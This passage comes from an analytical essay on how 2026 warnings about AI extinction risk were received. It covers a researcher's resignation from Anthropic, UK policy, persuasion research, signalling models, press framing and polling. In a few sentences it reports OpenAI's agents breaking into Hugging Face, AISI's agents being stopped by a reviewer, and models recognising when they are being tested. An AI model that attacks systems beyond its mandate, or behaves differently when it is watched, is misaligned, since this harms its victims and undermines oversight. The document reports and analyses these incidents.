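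The government did more in October, but from then on the causes of its actions are impossible to separate. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to consider loss of control and the reporting of near misses in connection with a cyber-security bill already before Parliament. Narayan told AI companies to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers." By then he could have been thinking of the September insiders as well as the summer's incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the plans for containing no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

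A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller's *Cyber security* says the resulting clause lets the government gather information when an incident stems from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, though companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller, who works for a security firm, writes that the attack on Hugging Face is widely seen as the reason for the change. This is only one opinion article, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, whereas a vigilant reviewer had stopped AISI's agents.

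AISI also depends on others for the access that makes its warnings possible. In September, Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers first, according to *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026). Testing had resumed by 12 October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. No source connects the interruption to the August report, but it shows that an official evaluator can lose access to the newest models because of a decision in another country, a problem the people building them don't have.

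The institute has still had one advantage over the academics of 2023 because it works for the government it is trying to inform. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as systems moved towards building their successors without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* attributes his remarks to AISI's research, which found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. He also spoke shortly after a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He proposed an international "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage their risks.

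## Why would a builder's warning be believed more, or less, than a critic's?

Few people who hear a warning about AI can check it, so a senator or a newspaper reader has to judge the claim partly by judging the speaker. Psychologists who study persuasion usually divide that judgement into knowledge, meaning whether the speaker is in a position to know, and motive, meaning whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. People who build frontier AI are generally in a better position to know than outside critics. Whether their motives also make them more believable depends on who is speaking, because a chief executive, a serving researcher and a researcher who has just resigned have very different things to gain or lose.

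A person's knowledge can also be a reason to believe him while his motive is a reason to doubt him. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) reported five experiments in which people estimated the value of hypothetical used cars from the list price, the opinions of advisers who had examined the car, or both. Some advisers knew more about cars than others, and some were friends of the buyer or the seller. The more an adviser knew, the more his opinion affected the estimates. AI executives are in much the same position as a good mechanic who is the seller's friend, who knows what the car is worth but has a reason to overstate it.

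### How much more do builders know?

Jacob Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he said was once science fiction but had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." Someone who trains models for a living can report that first-hand. The claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast, and daily work with today's models supports it much less directly.

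The public argument about extinction is mostly about forecasts too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared the optimistic with the pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about extinction, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence, agreed on the current state of the technology but differed on how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

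Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say on air may not be what convinced them. But if the finding holds more widely, experts already agree on much of what an insider knows best. Inside knowledge is more useful for forecasting the next model and for causal questions that a company can test, such as whether training a model not to deceive people stops the deception or only teaches the model to hide it. It is much less useful for judging whether governments would react in time.

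Building AI does not reliably make people afraid of it. Field asked his respondents how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The industry group had only about 18 members and the safety group about 10, and the industry respondents did not necessarily work at frontier developers. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that Coxon's "people building AI" means everyone who builds AI. People who know how to build a system also may not have studied how to control it. More than half of Field's respondents had never heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, or knew only its name.

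### Speakers who argue against their own interest

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the effect of such statements in a 1966 paper, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an argument, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor, that courts and prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate the general rule that people trust a speaker more when he has nothing to gain.

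Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tried to explain the effect in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes the design. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with industry, others that he had worked with environmentalists. The researchers also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

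The study distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background has distorted his view of the facts. He has a reporting bias if he sees the facts clearly but has a reason to misreport them, such as wanting to please his audience. Participants thought a lawyer with an environmental background was sincere but one-sided, and that a lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. Both were less persuasive than a lawyer who spoke against his background or his audience's views, because the only good explanation listeners could think of for his position was that the facts had compelled him to take it.

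The distinction helps in judging AI insiders because resigning addresses only one of the two biases. A researcher who leaves and gives up shares no longer has much reason to say what suits the company. But if he has spent three years among colleagues who all expect superintelligence soon, he may still sincerely describe a distorted picture of the facts. An outside critic can have the same problem, since someone who has campaigned against AI for ten years has probably read a lot of material that supports the campaign.

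The participants in the river experiment had no firm opinion at the start, but some people who hear a warning about AI already do. Wood's thesis tested the theory on people who disagreed with the speaker. Her participants, all women studying psychology, read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first, he strongly supported or opposed unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, he took whichever side the participant opposed on restricting pornography on campus. Participants thought Jim was less biased, more objective and more influenced by the evidence when his view on pornography went against his general outlook.

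It is doubtful whether he changed more minds. The effect on opinions was only marginally significant, and Wood reports it in opposite directions in her results and discussion sections. She also listed nine earlier studies that fitted the theory and at least two in which the predicted effects did not fully appear. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that people notice when a speaker takes an unexpected position than that this persuades them.

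Wood had expected extreme claims to fail to persuade, whoever made them, because listeners would attribute them to bias. Participants rated Jim as more objective when he took a moderate position, but they changed their own views just as much when his was extreme. However, her extreme message was only that a college should "definitely" allow or forbid pornography, which is far less extreme than a warning of human extinction. Some listeners do react as Wood predicted. A senior Democrat in Congress told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that people who came to the lawmaker with predictions as extreme as Coxon's usually undermined their own credibility.

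More recent experiments come from politics. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A correction from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the reform, was the most effective and worked on people of both parties. *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change* (2018), by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, similarly found that Republicans who affirmed the scientific consensus were the most effective speakers. These results are probably a better guide to AI than the student experiments, since the topics were real and people already had opinions about them. But these speakers were correcting factual errors, and believing an insider's forecast of catastrophe requires much more trust.

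A speaker's influence can depend on how involved the audience is. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. The speaker's likability swayed people who did not expect to discuss the topic later, but those who did responded to the number of arguments instead. Chaiken did not vary what the speaker stood to gain, so the result applies only loosely to insiders. Still, it suggests that a resignation would sway someone scrolling past a post more than it would sway a legislator who has to defend a bill.

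Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that people at first discounted claims from untrustworthy sources, but later tended to forget which source a claim came from and found it more acceptable. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect and have had great difficulty reproducing it. If the effect is real, a chief executive's warning that people suspect is advertising may become more persuasive a few months later.

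### What can words convey when they cost nothing?

Economists approach the same problem by asking what a speaker would choose to say. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model of what economists call cheap talk, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not. The expert can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

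In the simplest version of the model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A government wants its rules to be exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The expert wants them stricter by a fixed amount, *b*, and the government knows this. If the government believed whatever figure the expert gave, he would report the true danger plus *b*, so the government can't take his figure at face value.

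Vaguer messages can still be informative. When *b* is 0.1, the most informative arrangement has only two messages. The expert says "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The government sets its rules at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, when it hears "low", and at 0.65 when it hears "high". An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie. In general, the largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.01, there can be seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25, nothing the expert says carries any information.

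It is therefore hard to learn from an outside critic who would want strict rules almost regardless of the evidence, even if he is sincere and right. The model also makes the result about the criminal precise. Suppose a second expert wants rules 0.1 looser than the government would choose. His dividing line is at 0.7, so when he says "high", the government learns that the danger is between 0.7 and 1. The same word from the expert who wants strict rules could mean anything from 0.3 upwards.

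Regulation costs companies money, so an AI executive may resemble the expert who wants loose rules. But some rules would burden smaller rivals more, and talk of immense danger may also impress investors, so an executive may instead resemble the expert who wants strict rules. If listeners can't tell which kind of executive is speaking, they learn less from the warning than they would in the model, where everyone knows the direction of the bias.

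### What does a sacrifice prove?

A speaker can overcome the limits of cheap talk by sending a costly signal, which economists define as an act that is harder for an insincere person than for a sincere one. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, able workers get more education than others partly because studying is easier for them, so employers can use education to tell the two groups apart.

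Giving up shares can show that a researcher believes his own warning. Suppose his shares are worth $1 million. If he fears a catastrophe, being heard may be worth more to him than that, and he may doubt that he will live to spend the money. If he only wants attention, and would pay $300,000 for it, he will keep the shares. The sacrifice distinguishes the two motives because $1 million is more than he would give up for attention alone, but less than he might give up to be heard about a danger he fears.

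Giving up shares to issue a warning is evidence of sincerity only while an insincere person would gain little from doing the same. After Coxon's post, every researcher at a frontier developer knows how large an audience a resignation can attract, so the same sacrifice by the next person will be slightly weaker evidence. The sacrifice also doesn't show that the warning is correct, since people have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

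### A worked example

How far a warning should move a reasonable listener depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is serious than if it is slight. In an example with invented numbers, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is slight | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
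|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside critic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% | 4% |
| Employee who gives up equity | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% | 8% |
| Executive who also gains publicity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% | 7% |

Suppose the danger is serious in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. The employee resigns and warns in 20 of those 100 worlds and in 18 of the other 900. For a listener who sees the resignation, the chance that the danger is serious is therefore 20 in 38, or about 53%. The critic warns in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds but also in 450 of the others, so the danger is serious in only about 15% of the 530 worlds where he warns.

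The critic may be just as clever and honest as the employee, but his warning counts for less because he would quite probably have given it anyway. A critic who had spent years dismissing the danger and then changed his mind would have a much higher ratio, and so would an executive whose warning clearly hurt his company. As the last column shows, a critic's silence is fairly informative because critics usually speak up, while an employee's silence provides little information because most employees stay silent whether or not they are afraid.

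The 53% depends heavily on the figure of 0.02, which nobody has measured. If employees are more inclined to make dramatic exits, and the true figure is 0.1, the listener's belief after the warning is only 18%. People who disagree about how much Coxon's resignation proves may simply disagree about how often young researchers at AI companies would resign publicly over a danger that didn't exist.

### The people who did not resign

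The calculation applies to one employee whom the listener had picked out in advance, but the public had not heard of Coxon until he resigned. The public hears from whichever of a large company's many employees decide to leave and speak.

Suppose that 3,000 people work at the frontier developers, and that each has a 0.1% chance of resigning with a public warning even if the danger is slight. The chance that none of them does so is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of at least one such resignation. If the danger is serious and each person's chance is ten times higher, at least one resignation is practically certain. A resignation is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is slight. A listener who put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to about 10.5% on learning that somebody has resigned.

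The listener can learn much more from the number of resignations than from the first one. On these figures, he should expect about three resignations if the danger is slight and about 30 if it is serious. Three would be a reason to worry less than before. Twelve would raise his belief that the danger is serious to about 17%, and thirteen would raise it to about 67%.

A single resignation should not change anyone's mind that much. The jump comes from two unrealistic assumptions, that the listener knows both rates exactly and that each employee decides independently. Nobody has published the rate at which staff leave frontier developers over safety, and it would be hard to compile because some people leave quietly and others leave for several reasons. A sudden rise in the rate would still be worth noticing, particularly if it happened at several companies whose staff had not been talking to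 each other.

However, staff at these companies talk to each other. If two employees each gave up equity, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, they would together raise a listener's belief from 10% to about 92%, provided they had reached their conclusions separately. If the second had merely accepted what the first told him, the listener's belief would rise only to about 53%. Real colleagues are somewhere in between, because they see the same internal results, read the same essays and eat lunch together.

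Employees of an AI developer may have worried about AI safety before they became colleagues. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and the company attracts researchers with the same concerns, so widespread fear among its staff is partly a result of who applied for the jobs. The same applies to outside critics, since campaigners also recruit people who agree with them.

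### Coxon, his colleagues and the chief executives

Coxon's sacrifice was real but smaller than some headlines implied. He gave up his salary and his Anthropic shares, but he did not yet own the shares, which he told Axios begin to vest after six months at the company. Axios did not estimate their value. He also kept his equity in OpenAI. He was right that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," but a listener who suspects him of hyping AI in general could point to his OpenAI shares. That suspicion is rather strained, because he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and wanted measures that would probably reduce its value.

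The timing is good evidence that he was sincere. If he had wanted only an audience, he could have waited two months and had the shares too. Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo probably risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024, but far fewer people noticed.

His knowledge was more uneven. Three years of pretraining research at two companies made him a good witness on how fast models were improving. In four months at Anthropic, he learned how his colleagues talked, including what he called "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, but he wasn't there long enough to see how the company behaves when safety and a product launch conflict.

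Coxon's most important claim was about what other people believed, and his colleagues could confirm or deny it from direct knowledge. Evan Hubinger's reply that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone confirmed that belief, but it was not independent evidence of the danger. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Hubinger said he was worried about AI systems improving themselves until they became superintelligent, a process that "we have said is happening faster than we thought." The "we" suggests that he was drawing on an assessment he shared with the company. International Business Times reported that Coxon had taken the terms "endgame" and "crunch time" from his colleagues, and people who use the same phrases have probably been persuaded by the same conversations.

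Current employees such as Hubinger and Samuel Marks have more up-to-date knowledge than anyone who has left, but they still answer to their employer for what they say. How much they risk by warning the public depends on that employer. Amodei had signed the July letter himself, so an Anthropic researcher who signed it took little risk. The same signature would have been a much stronger signal at a company whose leaders opposed the letter. The anonymous signatories risked even less, although they could not have been seeking fame. Employees who stay also have to explain why they are still building something that they think might kill everyone. Marks's answer, that his safety research might prevent the worst outcomes, is reasonable, but someone who mainly wanted to keep a well-paid job could give it too.

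Chief executives know the most about their companies' plans, but they also have the most complicated motives. Altman gave up nothing when he agreed in September that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Amodei's essay also gave up nothing, except where it committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access. A company with something to hide would have more to lose from that access than an honest one would. The evaluators can also check some of what the company says, which makes those claims more credible than statements nobody can verify.

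The discussion so far concerns how a careful listener ought to weigh a warning. To find out how people really respond, a researcher could show everyone Coxon's words but attribute them to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned for one group, a serving executive for another, and a campaigner for a third. None of the persuasion experiments described above used a warning about AI. Field's survey came closer. He randomly gave AI experts one of four texts to read and asked for their views before and after. Three were by Stuart Russell, an academic; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about several technologies in 2000. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. But the texts differed in argument and style, so even if Russell's readers and Aschenbrenner's had responded very differently, a researcher could not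 tell whether the author or the argument was the cause.

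## How did the press frame the warnings?

People who learned of Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay from the news got a version that a journalist had shaped. In the best-known definition of framing, the communication researcher Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent, so as to define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement or suggest a remedy. A frame need not contain anything false. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have begun to vest, and about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a story opens with the shares, it is about one man's conscience and readers will ask whether he is sincere, but if it opens with the attack, it is about security and they will ask who failed to stop it.

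Reporters also have to decide whose views to report. In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that they "index" the news to mainstream political debate, so that the range of opinion in the news tends to match the range among officials and other powerful people. Reporters quote both sides when officials disagree, along with outside critics who support one of them. If officials agree, critics mostly disappear from the news or appear as eccentrics, however good their arguments are. Bennett tested this on The New York Times' coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and found that opposition in the newspaper rose and fell with opposition in Congress. This can happen without a conspiracy because officials can change what happens next and are easy to reach before a deadline.

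Bennett was writing about governments, but company executives have often decided what happens next in AI, so it seems reasonable to extend his thesis to them. If it holds, the press should treat extinction as a fringe subject while only academics and campaigners raise it, and as an ordinary one once chief executives do. Coverage should also turn against the executives when senators do.

### Whom do reporters quote about AI?

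The best-known evidence that industry leads the coverage predates ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets, both counting articles and sources and reading the text more closely. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources and academia about 17%. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that researchers found a very similar situation in Canada.

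Many of the academics in the news had ties to industry too. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues searched 114 major news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Academic standing had no significant relation to how often journalists named a researcher, and more than half of the 300 had no mentions.

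Working for a technology company may bring a researcher more press coverage. Brennen and colleagues point out that these companies have large press offices, and that reporters short of time go back to people who have given them good quotes before. But companies also hire academics who are already famous, so fame may lead to the industry job. Hinton, who had posts at both a university and Google, would fit either explanation.

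Newer studies also find industry voices prominent. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the articles tended to use "AI experts" for people from the industry but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The published analysis does not give the sample size. The figures of 33% in 2018 and 67% in 2024 do not establish a trend, because the first counts distinct sources in six British outlets and the second counts people quoted in one American newspaper.

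Reporters don't necessarily repeat whatever the industry tells them, even when it features prominently in their coverage. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, all from the year before generative AI took off. The tone was mostly cautious, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. It was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The effect may well have been the opposite in September 2026, when an article that quoted only Coxon and his colleagues was probably more frightening than one that also quoted outsiders, such as the security experts Hall interviewed.

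Industry does not lead the debate in every country. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined who wrote 74 Swedish articles on AI after ChatGPT's release. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group, including many of the pieces about long-term risk. Computer scientists tended to avoid long-term risk, and politicians and NGO representatives never wrote about it. Because the study counts authors, it shows who got space to make an argument, but Swedish reporters may have quoted a different mix of people.

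Even within the industry, reporters concentrate on a few people. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes a study of 12,000 articles published in 2025, in which Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Amodei 4%. Carma is a media-monitoring company that sells its analysis, and its coding is hard to check. If the numbers are roughly right, Amodei was still a minor figure in the press at the start of 2026, so his job title alone cannot explain the attention his September essay received.

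None of the studies of quoted sources looks separately at stories about extinction. Studies of which risks the press covers suggest that extinction was not a dominant subject before 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the harms described in news from 27 countries into six groups, and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the academic papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and found that journalists gave more weight to tangible harms. Misinformation, for instance, ranked seventh in the papers but was more prominent in the news.

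Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. When the newspapers assigned responsibility for the technology's ethical problems, they named society more often than individuals. A resignation story instead draws attention to one person and an employer. In experiments with television news around 1990, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers of stories about individual cases tended to hold individuals responsible, while viewers of stories about general conditions were more likely to hold society and government responsible. If the same is true of AI coverage, a story about Coxon may lead readers to judge him or Anthropic, although he wanted them to judge the AI race.

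### Five frames from September and October 2026

No one appears to have done a systematic count of the autumn's coverage yet, so any comparison of its frames relies on examples, and other examples might suggest a different balance.

Axios presented Coxon as a conscience-stricken whistleblower. Its headline on his resignation of 8 September used the word "whistleblower", and it reported the shares he had given up. In this frame, the employer is at fault, and the remedy is to protect the person who spoke and listen to him. The frame fit Coxon's financial sacrifice better than what he said, since he had not reported any broken rule.

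After Amodei's essay of 12 September, some journalists wrote about inventors who had lost control of their invention. Outlook India headlined its analysis "Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started". The words "Race They Started" make the leaders both credible and culpable. This story is at least as old as *Frankenstein*, and the way journalists describe generative AI may make it easier to tell. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) identifies a "Human-Like" frame in British news about generative AI that was absent from earlier news about big data. The weakness of the lost-control story is that it makes disaster look inevitable, whereas Amodei argued that developers could still choose to slow down.

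Suspicion of a marketing stunt was part of the story from the first day, because Coxon denied it in the thread itself. By 24 October, regulators in Washington had a related suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported for Axios that they were puzzled by OpenAI's and Anthropic's habit of publishing important news on Friday nights and at weekends. They wondered whether the companies were quietly trying to correct damaging stories before selling shares to the public, or whether inexperienced staff did not understand Washington. This suspicion was about public relations in general more than the extinction claim. Both suspicions frame the problem as manipulation of the public, to which the natural response is disbelief.

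The press often mentioned the race with China in stories about something else. The Indian Express's report on Amodei's essay of 12 September covered both his three steps for slowing down and his support for continued restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. When China is the main frame, the danger is that a rival develops advanced AI first, and a slowdown adds to that danger. Reporters were using this frame long before Coxon resigned. Barakat found that in early 2024 The New York Times was telling hero-and-villain stories about the United States against China, Anthropic against OpenAI, and humans against machines.

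In the moral-panic frame, the danger is talk about the technology rather than the technology itself. Curi took this view in an article of 24 October, arguing that AI leaders were turning a difficult regulatory debate into "an impossible moral panic" by putting digital sentience and global catastrophe at the centre of the conversation. The remedy in the headline is for the executives to "please shut up". The article quotes a letter in which Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

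Indexing explains this article fairly well. The four people Curi quotes by name are all members of Congress, two from each party, and most of the other criticism comes from unnamed officials and people close to them. Curi quotes no scientist or departed researcher and hardly discusses whether the danger is real. Six weeks earlier, Axios had built a story around Coxon. Two articles cannot show that Axios changed its editorial line, and Solender had already described "AI panic" in Congress soon after Coxon's post. But this is the kind of shift one would expect if reporters followed the most powerful people willing to talk.

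Coxon's rise fits the thesis badly. He held no office, was little known outside the field, and reached a huge audience on social media without needing an editor's approval. Reporters will cover a post with more than 100 million views whoever wrote it, because its popularity is news.

### One resignation in six headlines

Headline writers had to choose between the testimony, the accusation and the forecast in Coxon's thread.

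| Outlet or author | Words in the headline | What the story is about | Who or what is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheWrap | "AI 'Could Kill Us All'" | A forecast of extinction | The technology |
| Fortune | "gambling with our lives" | Reckless conduct | AI companies |
| Yeni Şafak | "'irresponsible' AI race" | Competition | Everyone in the race |
| PBS | "the dangers of AI development" | Danger in general | Nobody in particular |
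| Axios | "whistleblower" | A disclosure | His employer |
| Hall | "Security experts see a familiar fight" | Weak security | Poor oversight |

TheWrap's headline would probably lead readers to ask whether Coxon was right about extinction, while Yeni Şafak's would lead them to ask whether companies should be free to race, which is closer to what he wanted people to discuss. All six headlines left out two of his qualifications: that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Including either would have made the story calmer and more accurate. TheWrap did quote the thread at length, so anyone who read past the headline could find his accusation as well as his forecast.

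### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to stories about extinction however journalists frame them, arguing that they take attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a Washington Post article cited critics who thought that believers in the danger obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

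Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the objection as a formal argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation;
- companies steer public debate towards future risks;
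- politicians concentrate their proposals on future systems.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found both premises largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, also dominated policy discussions, but they usually downplayed risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the paper's seven authors is hardly neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

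That evidence predates 2026. The claim that executives dominate the discussion looks stronger after a month in which Amodei's essay set the agenda for rival chief executives. However, Amodei wanted outside evaluators and some government support, not self-regulation alone.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, registered their hypotheses in advance and let nobody take part twice.

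One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In June they asked all three questions.

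The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If such headlines also distract readers from immediate harms, those readers should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings of those harms.

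| Question about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 in February, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | +0.36 in May, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | −0.42 in May, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses, because a researcher who tests dozens will find some apparent effects by chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the objection. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is too close to dismiss. But the larger June experiment found no such fall, and the other differences all went the opposite way. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

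In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. A ten-point scale may be a poor way to express how much worse one outcome would be than another.

The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, apparently straight after people had read them. Months of coverage could have different effects, and in early 2024 no reader had heard of AI agents breaking into a company. The experiments also measured concern among readers, not attention from editors, funders or regulators. Survey participants can raise one rating without lowering another, but editors have limited space, committees have limited time for hearings, and funders have limited budgets. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants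 to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their main test used separate ratings.

A news desk that runs ten AI stories a week, one of them about extinction, might run four about extinction after a warning. If the total stays at ten, stories on other AI topics fall from nine to six. If the warning increases interest in AI so much that the total doubles, those stories rise to 16, although their share falls from 90% to 80%. Readers could be equally concerned about present harms in both cases. To settle whether the warnings drew attention away from other AI issues in 2026, researchers would have to count stories, hearings and grants before and after 8 September. Even then, the effects of the warnings would be hard to separate from those of the summer's incidents.

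The available institutional evidence gives the objection little support. Swoboda and colleagues note that Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding, and that searches for the subject held steady or grew. In October 2026 some politicians even saw the executives' unpopularity as a chance to talk about present harms. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Curi that his party should "go on offense to protect workers and kids" and make an issue of data centres and the AI industry's political money.

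## Did the warnings change public opinion?

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a majority saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. Many already held these views in the spring, before Jacob Coxon resigned or Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans the same question before and after 8 September, and the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose by three percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance.

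### Opinion was souring long before September

In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar shift in an annual survey with Bentley University, and YouGov found one between December 2024 and June 2025. Each row of the table compares responses to the same question on two dates.

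| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
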